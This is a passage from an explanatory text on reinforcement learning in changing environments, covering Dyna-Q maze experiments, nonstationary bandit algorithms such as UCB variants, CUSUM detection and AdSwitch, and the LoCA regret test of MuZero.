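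The agent discovers the change by walking to the old gap and hitting the wall. The model entry for that move is now correct, but the values of the cells leading there are still stale. Planning lowers them slowly because each update uses values that are themselves stale. Suppose the cell below the old gap had a value of 0.6 and the discount factor is 0.95. According to the corrected model, moving up leaves the agent in the same cell with no reward. That cell still has a value of 0.6, so even a full update lowers the value of moving up only to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The neighbouring cells have stale values too. If each round of updates lowers the highest value by 5%, halving it takes 14 rounds. Until the old values fade, the agent keeps returning to the closed gap.

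Recovery can take much longer than 800 steps. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, reran the experiment 30 times with a maze whose shortest path grew from 10 steps to 16. With 50 extra updates per step, Dyna-Q reached the goal about 42 times in the first 1,000 steps but only 10 times in the 2,000 steps after the change. An agent that found the new path after 800 steps could have reached the goal 75 times in the remaining 1,200. The runs varied widely, so probably a few recovered well and most hardly recovered at all. An agent without planning reached the goal about three times before the change and, on average, less than once after it.

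### A better path opens

In the other maze, only a long path was open at first. After 3,000 steps, Sutton opened a shortcut and left the long path as it was. Dyna-Q kept taking the long path and earning rewards at the same rate as before.

The agent's model still had a wall where the shortcut had opened, so the model itself was stale. The cached values agreed with the model, and further planning only confirmed them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a Dyna agent with one incorrect transition in its model may reinforce a wrong value many times.

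Occasional random moves are unlikely to lead the agent to the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut begins five cells to the right of the start, while the agent's values favour going left. If it moves in one of four directions at random one time in ten, it goes right on one step in 40. The chance of five such moves in a row is about one in 100 million.

Planning can therefore correct values only where the model is up to date. Once the agent has run into the closed gap, more planning helps. After the shortcut opens, the agent has to explore to find it, but nothing on its usual path prompts it to, because every step there turns out as predicted. Model entries therefore have the same asymmetry as cached values, in that those that are too pessimistic persist.

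### A bonus for actions not tried lately

Sutton's solution was an agent called Dyna-Q+, which found the shortcut. It keeps count of how many steps have passed since it last tried each action in each state. When it updates values from its model, it adds a bonus to the remembered reward:

r + κ√τ

Here τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action, and κ is a small constant that scales the bonus. The bonus doubles when τ quadruples.

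Suppose an agent is in a cell from which its known path is worth 0.6. It could instead test a wall, which its model predicts would leave it where it is. With a discount factor of 0.95, the lost step reduces the value to 0.57, so the test becomes worthwhile when the bonus, κ√τ, exceeds 0.03. If κ is 0.001, this happens after 900 steps. If the wall is still there, τ returns to zero and the agent goes back to its path. If the wall has opened, the agent corrects its model, and planning can work out the shorter route.

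Planning also spreads the bonus backward through the maze like any other reward, so the agent can travel a long way to test a distant wall. If the agent added the bonus only when choosing its next move, the bonus would affect only the actions available in its current cell. But a Dyna-Q+ agent's stored values include the bonuses, so they no longer estimate reward alone.

The size of κ matters a lot. Rawat also tested Dyna-Q+ in the blocking maze, with κ at 0.0001, and found that it recovered no faster than Dyna-Q. In the example above, an agent with this κ would wait 90,000 steps before testing the wall. After 1,000 steps the bonus would be only about 0.003, which would change the agent's choice only if the value of its cell had already fallen to about 0.06. Rawat suggests that a larger bonus or a longer experiment might have revealed a difference between the two agents.

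With a larger bonus, the agent spends more time checking walls that have not moved. Before the shortcut opened, Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent earned rewards at a slightly lower rate than Dyna-Q, although it had learned the long path sooner. In a maze that never changed, its total reward would eventually fall behind Dyna-Q's. Sutton suggested that the agent could learn how large the bonus should be from how often its surroundings change.

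### Which values to update first

When an agent does discover a change, most of Dyna-Q's random updates are wasted on values that the change has not yet reached. *Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993) describes a method that uses past experience to put the important updates first. The agent keeps a queue of actions, ordered by how much an update would change their values. After updating the action at the front, it uses its model to find actions that lead to the state where that action is taken, and adds those whose values would now change noticeably to the queue.

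In the two-door example, the payoff at X falls from 10 to 2. The step from A to X goes to the front of the queue, and a full update lowers its value by 8. The model lists Left as the action that leads to A, so Left comes next and drops from 9 to 1.8. These two updates correct every stale value, and the agent never updates the path to Y. In mazes, this method often finds the best path five to ten times as fast as random updates. Like Dyna-Q, though, it misses a shortcut that the agent has not seen, because that shortcut adds nothing to the queue.

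### Barriers that move every night

Sutton's mazes changed only once, and the agent always knew its exact position. In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) simulated a harder problem. Each day an agent had to get from its home to food on a 15-by-15 grid, seeing only the cells next to it. Barriers filled 30% of the grid, and about a tenth of them moved each night. The agent slipped on 2% of moves, which made it lose track of its position.

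The researchers compared several agents on 50 grids for 20 days each. Whenever their main strategy fails, the agents in the table that use a path, a smell or a map explore the cells they have visited least that day.

| Agent | Average steps to food |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1,965 |
| Only explores the least-visited cells | 250 |
| Repeats yesterday's path | 209 |
| Follows the smell of food | 99 |
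| Plans with a remembered map | 80 |
| Knows the whole grid | 15.5 |

The path agent stores one action for each location, much like a model-free learner's stored rule. When nothing moved and the agent never slipped, it needed 39 steps on average, compared with 70 for the smell agent. With moving barriers and slips, it took more than twice as long as the smell agent. The map agent needed 18 steps in the unchanging grid and 80 in the changing one, or about 50 excluding the initial search for the food.

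The map agent did well partly because it estimated how quickly its memories went out of date. It kept up to five days of observations and learned how often a memory of a given age was still correct. With a tenth of the barriers moving each night, a barrier seen yesterday is still there about 90% of the time, and one seen two days ago about 81%. The agent used such estimates to build a likely map, planned a path, and replanned if it hit an unexpected barrier. When Madani and colleagues stopped updating its memory after day 10, its performance got worse, even though it had seemed to be done learning.

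An agent that remembers only the latest result can do worse than one that remembers further back. In another test, the food alternated daily between two corners, so it was always where it had been two days before. An agent with one day of memory needed 178 steps on average, while one with two days needed 28. Dyna-Q would have the same trouble as the first agent because it overwrites each entry with the latest result. But forgetting can help when walls move often. *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory* (2026) describes an agent for mazes in which a fifth of the walls move every few steps. The agent's short-term memory fades, so it forgets passages that no longer exist.

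Planning also stops helping when the map is too unreliable. As slips became more common, the map agent recorded barriers and food in the wrong places more often, and eventually an agent that followed smell and otherwise moved mostly at random did better.

Madani and colleagues also tried a deep Q-network, a model-free learner that computes its values with a neural network. On a grid without barriers, it took about 200 days to get its average down to 20 steps. With barriers on a tenth of the cells, it sometimes needed tens of thousands of steps in a day, and this happened more often when the barriers were moved. The researchers tried only a few settings, so a better-tuned network might have avoided these failures.

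### How far the agent can see

An agent that updates its map correctly still has to wait until it can see what has changed. Sun (2026) measured this delay in *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models*, using a simulated circular maze where an agent tilts the floor to roll a ball through gates in ring-shaped walls. A "frozen" agent never updated its map, a "local" agent updated its map of a gate when that gate came into view, and an "oracle" agent learned of every change immediately.

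The three agents did about equally well while the maze stayed the same. When a gate on the planned route closed, the frozen agent kept heading for it and failed. The oracle turned away almost immediately. The local agent recovered only after it could see the gate. The farther it could see, the sooner it changed its route, and its delay tended to be longer the farther it was from the gate at the time of the change (rank correlation 0.81).

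Sun then gave the local agent a way to anticipate changes. In this version of the maze, the state of one gate matched that of the next 90% of the time. The agent learned this relation by pooling what it had seen at different gates. After 64 episodes it predicted the next gate correctly 89.8% of the time, close to the best possible 90%, and it did equally well at a pair of gates it had not seen in training. It also had to correct its route only 0.4 times per episode instead of 1.7.

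In 15 test runs where a change blocked the route, the local agent without this memory spent an average of 7.8 seconds heading for a gate that had closed. The agent with the memory turned away within a hundredth of a second, before it could see the gate. In another 15 runs, the change did not affect the best route, and both agents finished in the same time.

A real robot would probably gain less, because Sun had built the relation between the gates into the maze and the agents never misread a gate they could see. When Sun made the changes unrelated to one another, the agent predicted the next gate no better than chance, however many episodes it had seen.

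## A slot-machine problem whose payoffs switch

In Sutton's maze, an agent had to make a long detour before it could find the shortcut. In the *multi-armed bandit* problem, a gambler faces several slot machines, or *arms*, pulls one in each round, and sees only what that arm pays. The gambler can try any arm in a single pull, which makes it much easier to calculate how long a learner takes to notice a change and how much reward it loses through the delay.

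Suppose arm A pays 1 on 60% of pulls and arm B pays 1 on 40%, and both otherwise pay nothing. After 5,000 rounds, B starts paying 1 on 90% of pulls. The learner stores each arm's average payoff as its cached value, so B's stored average of 0.4 is now stale. A bandit whose payoffs change over time is *nonstationary*.

Researchers score a learner by its *regret*. Each round adds the difference between the average payoff of the best arm at that moment and the average payoff of the arm the learner pulled. Before the change, each pull of B adds 0.2 to the regret. Afterwards, each pull of A adds 0.3. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, the learner never gets better. If it grows like √T, the average loss per round is ten times smaller after 1,000,000 rounds than after 10,000.

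### How many pulls, and how often

A standard way to choose is the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule. The learner adds a bonus to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total:

average + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. After 5,000 rounds, B's bonus covers the gap of 0.2 if the learner has pulled B about 426 times. (Taking A's smaller bonus into account lowers the figure to about 250.)

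If B's estimate is the average of 426 pulls at 0.4, raising it to A's 0.6 takes 284 new pulls at 0.9. A learner that instead moves its estimate 5% of the way toward each new payoff needs only 10.

The number of rounds this takes depends on how often the learner pulls B. An *ε-greedy* learner usually takes the arm with the higher average but sometimes picks an arm at random. If it picks at random one time in ten, it pulls B about once in 20 rounds. At that rate, the 284 pulls take 5,680 rounds and add about 1,600 to the regret, while the 10 pulls take 200 rounds and add about 57.

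The old pulls slow UCB down less. Once it tries B again, an average payoff raises B's mean by about 0.0012 and lowers its bonus by only 0.0002, so B's total rises and UCB tends to pull it again. But the wait for that first pull grows with time. Around round 5,000, UCB tries B about once in 100 rounds. If nothing had changed by round 1,000,000, it would try B about once in 20,000 rounds.

As in the two-door example, a learner needs no exploration to correct an option it overrates, but old pulls still delay the correction. Suppose A's payoff had dropped from 0.6 to 0.2 after 4,574 pulls. A learner that averages all its pulls would need another 4,574 pulls of A before its estimate fell to B's 0.4, while the learner with the 5% step would need 14.

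Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, proved that an ε-greedy learner that averages all of each arm's past rewards can have regret of at least T/8 over T rounds, whatever its exploration rate. In their example, one arm always pays 0.5, while another pays 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second. The second arm's average passes 0.5 only when its ones outnumber its zeros. Random exploration samples that arm about equally often before and after the change, so in about half of runs its average never passes 0.5. They also constructed an example in which a single change makes UCB's regret grow in proportion to T.

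### Forgetting on purpose

In 2008 Aurélien Garivier and Eric Moulines analysed two versions of UCB that forget. *Sliding-window UCB* uses only the last τ rounds. It computes each arm's average from the pulls in that window and adds the bonus

c √(ln min(t, τ) / N),

where N is the number of times the learner pulled the arm within the window and c sets the size of the bonus. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the window as a discount of 100% on everything older than τ.

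*Discounted UCB*, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed in 2006, fades old payoffs gradually. A payoff from k rounds ago gets the weight γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. (This discount applies to past payoffs, not to future ones as in TD learning.) The learner uses the weights twice:

average = (sum of γᵏ × payoff) / N

bonus = c √(ln n / N)

N is now the sum of the weights of the arm's pulls, and n is the sum over all arms.

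Forgetting also makes these learners explore. As old pulls of B drop out of the window or fade, N shrinks and B's bonus grows until the learner tries B again. The growing bonus in Dyna-Q+ similarly led the agent to retest old walls.

The right amount of forgetting depends on S, the number of changes the learner will face. In their experiments, Cao, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*, followed Garivier and Moulines in setting

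τ = 2√(T ln T / S) and γ = 1 − ¼√(S / T).

For 10 changes in 100,000 rounds, this gives a window of 679 rounds or a discount of 0.9975, which is a memory of about 400 rounds. If the gaps between the arms stay fixed, regret grows no faster than √(ST ln T) with the window and √(ST) ln T with the discount.

A learner that forgets has to keep relearning that B is worse, even if nothing changes. If it uses the same bonus as ordinary UCB but applies it to a window of 679 rounds, it plays B in about 106 rounds of every window. Over 100,000 stable rounds, its regret is about 3,100, compared with about 100 for ordinary UCB.

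The main theorem of Mendelson and Tadmor shows that no choice of window avoids this problem. With at most one change and K arms, the worst-case regret of sliding-window UCB is at least

(1/20) × min{T, (K ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3)}.

If the window is short, the learner loses too much by relearning small differences when the payoffs never change. If it is long, some changes leave the learner on the wrong arm until the old payoffs drop out of the window. EXP3.S, an older method that chooses arms at random and keeps some chance of picking each, has regret of order √(KT ln(KT)) on the same problems. When T grows a thousandfold, T^(2/3) grows by a factor of 100 and √T by a factor of about 32. The theorem is compatible with the earlier bound because the theorem's worst cases use gaps that depend on the window's length.

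### The price of low regret in a stable world

A learner can lower its regret by rarely trying B, as long as B stays worse. Garivier and Moulines proved that such a learner must be slow to discover some changes.

Suppose a learner pulls B 500 times in 100,000 stable rounds, about as often as ordinary UCB would. Divide the rounds into 1,000 blocks of 100. The learner makes half a pull of B per block on average, so in at least one block its expected number of pulls is at most one half. It therefore has at least a 50% chance of not pulling B at all in that block.

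Now let B pay 0.9 on average in that block only. Until the learner pulls B, it sees the same payoffs as in the stable world and so behaves the same way. At least half the time, it misses the improvement entirely and loses 0.3 × 100 = 30.

The same argument works for any number N of pulls. In the stable world, the learner's regret is proportional to N. With blocks of T/(2N) rounds, the regret from a missed improvement is proportional to T/N. The product of N and T/N is T, so the two regrets can't both be smaller than √T. Therefore, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T once payoffs may change. For ordinary UCB, N grows only like ln T, so an unfortunate change can cause regret proportional to T/ln T.

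### Payoffs that drift

Counting changes works badly when payoffs drift a little in every round. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) limits the total size of the changes. The largest change in any arm's average payoff from each round to the next, summed over the whole run, may not exceed a *variation budget* V. B's rise from 0.4 to 0.9 adds 0.5 to this sum whether it happens at once or in 500 small steps.

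They proved that the worst-case regret of any learner is then at least a constant times (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). The proof divides the run into batches and gives one randomly chosen arm a slight advantage in each. Take two arms, 1,000,000 rounds and a budget of 1. In every batch of 10,000 rounds, one arm pays 0.51 on average and the other 0.50. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 pulls, so the batch ends at about the time the learner could have found the better arm. The better arm is then chosen at random again, so what the learner found doesn't help in the next batch. Total regret over the 100 batches is on the order of 10,000, whereas regret proportional to √T would be on the order of 1,000.

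Longer batches would give the learner time to find the better arm. If the batches were shorter, the better arm would change more often, so the budget would allow it only a smaller advantage and the learner would lose less per round. Besbes and colleagues describe the learner's problem as a conflict between remembering and forgetting, because old payoffs reduce the effect of chance on an average but bias it if the arm has changed. They also give a method whose regret matches the lower bound up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of arms. However, the regret grows in proportion to T if the budget does.

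### Keeping a running sum

A learner can keep everything until it has evidence of a change and then start again, instead of always forgetting at the same rate. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) combines UCB with the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

The test takes the average of an arm's first M payoffs as a baseline, u. After each later payoff y, it updates two sums:

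upper ← max(0, upper + y − u − ε)

lower ← max(0, lower + u − y − ε)

The upper sum grows when payoffs are above the baseline, and the lower sum grows when they are below it. The small allowance ε pulls both sums back toward zero when nothing has changed. The test signals a change if either sum reaches a threshold h.

Suppose arm B has a baseline of 0.4, an allowance of 0.1 and a threshold of 2. A win then adds 0.5 to the upper sum and a loss subtracts 0.5. In the series below, B improves after the sixth pull.

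| Pull of B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Lower sum | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The alarm comes on the twelfth pull, six pulls after the change. But four wins in a row would also have set it off, and an arm that pays 40% of the time produces those fairly often. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and real ones later. For the upper sum in this example, the averages are:

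| Threshold | Pulls until a false alarm | Pulls until a real change sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 800 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 49,800 | 24.8 |

Doubling the threshold from 5 to 10 doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 60 times rarer, which is why detection can work well over long runs. Liu and colleagues proved that, in general, the delay grows in proportion to the threshold while their bound on the number of false alarms falls exponentially.

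A test with a short average delay may still raise a few alarms very late, and each of these can lose the learner a lot of reward. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, therefore measure the delay that a test exceeds only with some small probability. They propose two tests for learners that don't know the payoff distribution from before or after the change, and prove that this delay grows with the length of the run at the slowest possible rate.

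### Making the learner pull arms it dislikes

In the table, B's detector needs about 25 pulls of B to reach a threshold of 10. If the learner has stopped pulling B, that detector gets no data, and A's detector can't help because A's payoffs haven't changed. Liu and colleagues' method, CUSUM-UCB, runs a separate detector for each arm and picks an arm at random in a fraction α of rounds. When a detector raises an alarm, the method erases the record of that detector's arm.

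Suppose B is worse for 100,000 rounds and then improves, and the learner can find out only through forced pulls. If it pulls B in 2% of rounds, it loses about 400 in reward on forced pulls before the change. The 25 pulls it needs afterwards take 1,250 rounds, during which it loses about another 370. At 0.2%, it loses only 40 on forced pulls but over 3,700 during the delay. At 20%, it loses 4,000 on forced pulls and 30 during the delay.

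Cao and colleagues' M-UCB uses a simpler test. It compares the older and newer halves of an arm's last w payoffs and signals a change if their totals differ by more than a threshold b. It then erases all the arms' records. For two arms, 100,000 rounds and changes of 0.5, their formulas give a window of about 1,140 pulls and a threshold of 118. After B improves, each new pull of B adds 0.5 to the difference on average, so the alarm takes about 236 pulls. This is much slower than CUSUM in the example above, because Cao and colleagues chose the threshold to make even one false alarm unlikely for any payoffs between 0 and 1.

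Both methods have regret bounds close to √(ST), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of arms. The proofs require changes that are large enough and far enough apart, and the best settings again depend on how many changes there will be. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) generalizes the analysis. It bounds the total regret by adding up the regret from late detection, from forced pulls and from the underlying bandit algorithm between changes, so a designer can replace the detector or the algorithm separately.

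*A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) reduces the rate of forced pulls over time and resets the schedule after each alarm, with regret of order √(KMT log T), where M is the number of stable stretches. Forced pulls may be unnecessary if every relevant change shows up in what the learner normally sees. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a control problem of this kind, using a detector that monitors the system's ordinary output. Its regret bound grows only logarithmically.

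### Clicks on Yahoo! articles

Liu et al. and Cao et al. both tested their methods on click records from Yahoo!'s front page, treating each article as an arm and each click as a payoff of 1.

With five articles, CUSUM-UCB's regret grew roughly as T^0.69, while that of discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB grew in proportion to T. With 100 articles, CUSUM-UCB's exponent rose to 0.85 and the other two stayed at 1. In a simulation where arms changed at random times, the exponents were 0.72 for CUSUM-UCB, 0.84 for sliding-window UCB and 0.89 for discounted UCB. Liu and colleagues tuned the methods using the number of changes, which a learner in the real world would rarely know.

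In the other test, with six articles, M-UCB had about 60% less regret than the sliding-window and discounted methods and half the regret of EXP3.S. The theory requires changes of at least 0.64, but all the actual changes were below 0.1, so Cao and colleagues see this result as a sign that M-UCB works even when its assumptions fail.

But M-UCB's detector probably had little to do with the result. With the reported settings, it raised an alarm only if the two halves of an 800-pull window differed by at least about 108 clicks, a jump of about 0.27 in the click rate. An alarm was therefore very unlikely, and M-UCB must have run mostly as ordinary UCB with some forced pulls. The test suggests that when changes are small, a learner may do better to ignore them than to keep forgetting old data.

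### AdSwitch

Most of the methods so far require a rough estimate in advance of how often payoffs will change. *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) introduced AdSwitch, the first algorithm to reach the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors, without that estimate. AdSwitch drops arms that look worse but occasionally checks them again, and restarts when it detects a change.

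Confirming a change of size d takes about 1/d² pulls, so large changes take few pulls to confirm. The learner can also ignore changes that don't affect which arm is best, such as a rise of 0.1 in B when B is 0.2 worse than A. *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information* (Auer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains how AdSwitch uses both facts. At random times, it commits to pulling a dropped arm often enough to detect a change of a certain size. It does this less often for small changes, and never for changes too small to close the gap with the best arm.

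To see why this works, suppose that in each round the learner starts a check for changes of size d with probability p × d.

- Each check takes about 1/d² pulls, which each cost at most about d. Checks of this size therefore cost at most about p per round, whatever d is.
- If the arm improves by d, the next check of that size starts after about 1/(pd) rounds. The learner loses at most d in each of them, or about 1/p in total.

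Over T rounds with S changes, the total is about pT + S/p. This is smallest at p = √(S/T), where it equals 2√(ST). S is not an input to AdSwitch, so it uses the number of changes it has detected so far. With K arms, its regret is of order √(KST), up to logarithmic factors.

Auer, Chen and colleagues stress that the pulls for a check have to come close together, so that the learner collects enough evidence soon after it starts the check. Spreading the same pulls over the whole run would not work as well.

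AdSwitch is harder to run than to analyse. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) points out that the algorithm's designers did not optimise its detectors for speed, and the paper tests only a simplified version on short runs.

Later work refines what should count as a change. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) argues that a good learner should not be affected when a bad arm changes but stays bad. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021) gives an algorithm whose regret depends only on the unknown number of "significant" shifts, which can be far smaller than the total number of changes.

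Levy, Touitou and Rosenberg (2026), in *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes*, consider a catalogue where a few items go in and out of fashion and the rest stay the same. Suppose 10 of 1,000 arms change 100 times and the other 990 never do. A bound based on the total number of arms and changes grows like √(1,000 × 101 × T). Their algorithm is given the class of each arm, but not how often each class changes. Its bound grows like √(2 × (990 + 10 × 101) × T), about one-fifth as large.

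The result also extends beyond separate arms. In a *linear* bandit, each option has several features and its payoff is a weighted sum of them, so pulling one option gives information about others. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) solved a long-standing open problem by showing how to reach the best rate in this setting without knowing the number of changes, even when an opponent picks the payoffs in response to the learner's choices.

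### Restarting a whole reinforcement learner

In full reinforcement learning, a change can affect both the reward for an action and the state that follows it. Wei and Luo's *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) describes MASTER, a wrapper that adapts many algorithms designed for stable environments to changing ones.

MASTER works in blocks whose lengths are powers of two. It runs one copy of the base algorithm for the whole block and starts fresh copies at random times for shorter stretches. At any moment, the copy with the shortest current stretch chooses the actions while the others pause. The fresh copies have no old data, so they explore again and, like the checks in AdSwitch, can find improvements that the long-running copy would miss.

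Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward available, similar to UCB's totals. MASTER uses these estimates in two tests:

- If a copy that has just finished earned far more on average than the lowest estimate in the block so far, the environment has probably improved.
- If the rewards since the start of the block are far below the estimates, it has probably got worse.

After an alarm, MASTER restarts the base algorithm and discards all stored values, including those that are still correct, so it doesn't need to identify which ones are stale. In theory, its regret has the best possible order, √(ST) up to logarithmic factors, without prior information about the changes.

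Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, noticed that the tests require differences too large to occur in practice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the differences can't exceed 1, but in a run of 100,000 rounds, the first test requires a difference of at least 34 and the second at least 11. They calculated that both tests can work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion rounds. (By their formula, the second test alone could detect a change in runs of about 80 million rounds or more.) With the settings Wei and Luo suggest for a bandit with two arms, the minimum is 143 billion.

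MASTER's regret bound has a similar problem. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds can't exceed T, but the bound is higher than T for all runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

MASTER was also tested on five-armed bandits for up to 100,000 rounds. It signalled no changes in 4,000 runs of each 100,000-round setting. Its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted at random, on average every 20 rounds. Methods with standard change detectors did consistently better. One of these methods, which combines UCB with a likelihood-ratio test, signalled 9 changes on average when there were 10 of moderate size.

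These experiments covered only bandits. Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that a method that fails on the simplest case will probably fail on harder ones too, and the limits on the two tests apply to every setting that satisfies Wei and Luo's assumptions. The objection concerns MASTER's large constants, so a sharper analysis might still justify its design. *DAL* (2025) replaces the two tests with ordinary change detectors and forced exploration. Like MASTER, it can wrap around different bandit algorithms without prior information about the changes.

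### When to forget and when to detect

Detection has the advantage when changes are abrupt, fairly large and rare. Between alarms, the learner can use all its data and explore less and less, while a learner with a fixed window must keep relearning what it has forgotten. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues where one arm switched between two average payoffs, CUSUM-UCB's lead over sliding-window UCB grew as the gap between the arms shrank. Telling two similar arms apart takes many pulls, and a window discards most of them.

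A detector needs a stable stretch to learn its baseline. When Gerogiannis and colleagues spread 10 moderate changes over 100,000 rounds, a detector with forced pulls signalled about 8 times. With 3,163 changes, or one every 32 rounds, it signalled only 98 times. The detection methods still had less regret than random restarts, but the comparison didn't include a sliding window, which discards old rewards and may well have done better with such frequent changes.

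In their experiments, two detection methods without forced pulls had less regret than the one with them, probably because UCB still tried every arm fairly often in runs of this length. In a much longer run, UCB would pull the worse arms too rarely to be relied on to detect changes in them.

Slow drift favours forgetting too, because there is no single moment to detect and some detectors adapt to the drift. Liu and colleagues also tried a test that compares each payoff with a running average instead of a fixed baseline. It did slightly better than CUSUM when changes were rare, but worse on the Yahoo! data with five articles, where changes were more frequent. The researchers suggest that the running average moved with the payoffs before the test could signal a change.

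*Agent57* (2020), a deep reinforcement learning agent for Atari games, uses a sliding-window UCB bandit to choose among ways of playing that range from cautious to exploratory. Their payoffs drift because the agent's own network keeps learning, so a restart at every change would make little sense. (Other deep agents watch for changes with the help of a learned model, as the section on PlaNet and Dreamer describes.)

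## MuZero after a reward changes in one corner of the task

Unlike MASTER, which restarts after every alarm, a learner with a good model should be able to correct the one reward that changed, keep the rest, and work out what to do differently everywhere else. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) adapted revaluation experiments from psychology to test whether a program can do this. They tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model and plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level without knowing the rules in advance.

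### Two ends and a one-way passage

LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The task has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T1 gives a reward of 4, reaching T2 gives a reward of 2, and all other rewards are 0. Later, the reward at T1 drops to 1.

Changing this one number changes the best route almost everywhere. In the simplest version, a grid of 25 by 4 cells, the discount factor is 0.97. The agent should take up to 22 extra steps to reach a reward twice as large, because 0.97²² is just over one half. From nearly every cell, it should therefore head for T1 before the change and T2 after it.

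The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains on the whole task, with T1 paying 4, until its learning has settled.
2. T1 now pays 1. The agent starts every episode close to T1, beyond a one-way passage, so it sees the new reward but can't return to the rest of the task.
3. The agent trains on the whole task again, with T1 still paying 1.

During the third phase, the researchers regularly pause the learning and start the agent about halfway between the two ends. The *top-terminal fraction*, f, is the share of these test episodes in which the agent reaches T2 within a time limit. The *LoCA regret* adds up the shortfalls:

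regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the result of the i-th test and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If the tests come every 500 steps and give 0, 0.2, 0.6 and then always 1, the regret is (1 + 0.8 + 0.4) × 500 = 1,100. An agent that has already worked out the consequences of the new reward scores 1 from the first test onward, so its regret is zero.

### Slow learners with perfect scores

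Van Seijen and colleagues ran several simple learners on the grid, with and without the first two phases. The table gives the average regret over ten runs, in thousands of training steps.

| Learner | Without the first two phases | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (model-free) | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa with eligibility traces (model-free) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| One-step model, updates only the current state's value | 10.25 | 1.72 |
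| One-step model, recomputes all values at every step | 7.29 | 0.00 |

They then handicapped the full planner in two ways. With a tenth of the learning rate, its regret without the first two phases rose from 7.29 to 78.79, but its LoCA regret stayed at zero. When they instead added an irrelevant random variable that made the number of states five times as large, its regret without the first two phases was 32.98, similar to Sarsa's, but its LoCA regret was again zero. LoCA regret distinguished this planner from Sarsa because even a slow learner had finished building its model by the time scoring began.

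A model helps only if the agent uses it well. When the number of states increased tenfold, the LoCA regret of the learner that updates one value at a time rose to 15.67, slightly worse than Sarsa's.

### Predictions that assume old habits

For each state and action, an *n-step model* stores where the agent will be n steps later and how much reward it will collect on the way. These predictions depend on the policy the agent followed during training, because that policy determines every action after the first. A one-step model doesn't depend on that policy, because it covers only the first action.

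| Model | Without the first two phases | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| Two steps | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| Five steps | 34.51 | 34.77 |

Looking further ahead helped the agents learn a task from scratch but made them much slower to adapt when the reward changed. The five-step model needed as much training to adapt as it would have needed to learn from scratch.

Suppose an agent in the middle of the grid has learned to go left to T1 and now considers a step right, toward T2. The two-step model predicts one step right and then, out of habit, one step left, back to the start. The five-step model predicts one step right and four left, which puts the agent three cells closer to T1. Neither model predicts that any action will bring the agent closer to T2. Knowing that T1 now gives a reward of only 1 doesn't help the agent find the other route. It has to start behaving differently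 in the third phase before its predictions can change.

A successor table has the same weakness, as with the side door to room Z. It should therefore also fail the LoCA test from most cells, even though only a reward has changed.

### What MuZero stores

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions that MuZero learns together:

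- The representation function turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, a list of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function gives each hidden state a value and a policy, which is a probability for each action.

The hidden state doesn't have to describe the surroundings. It only has to be useful for predicting rewards, values and policies.

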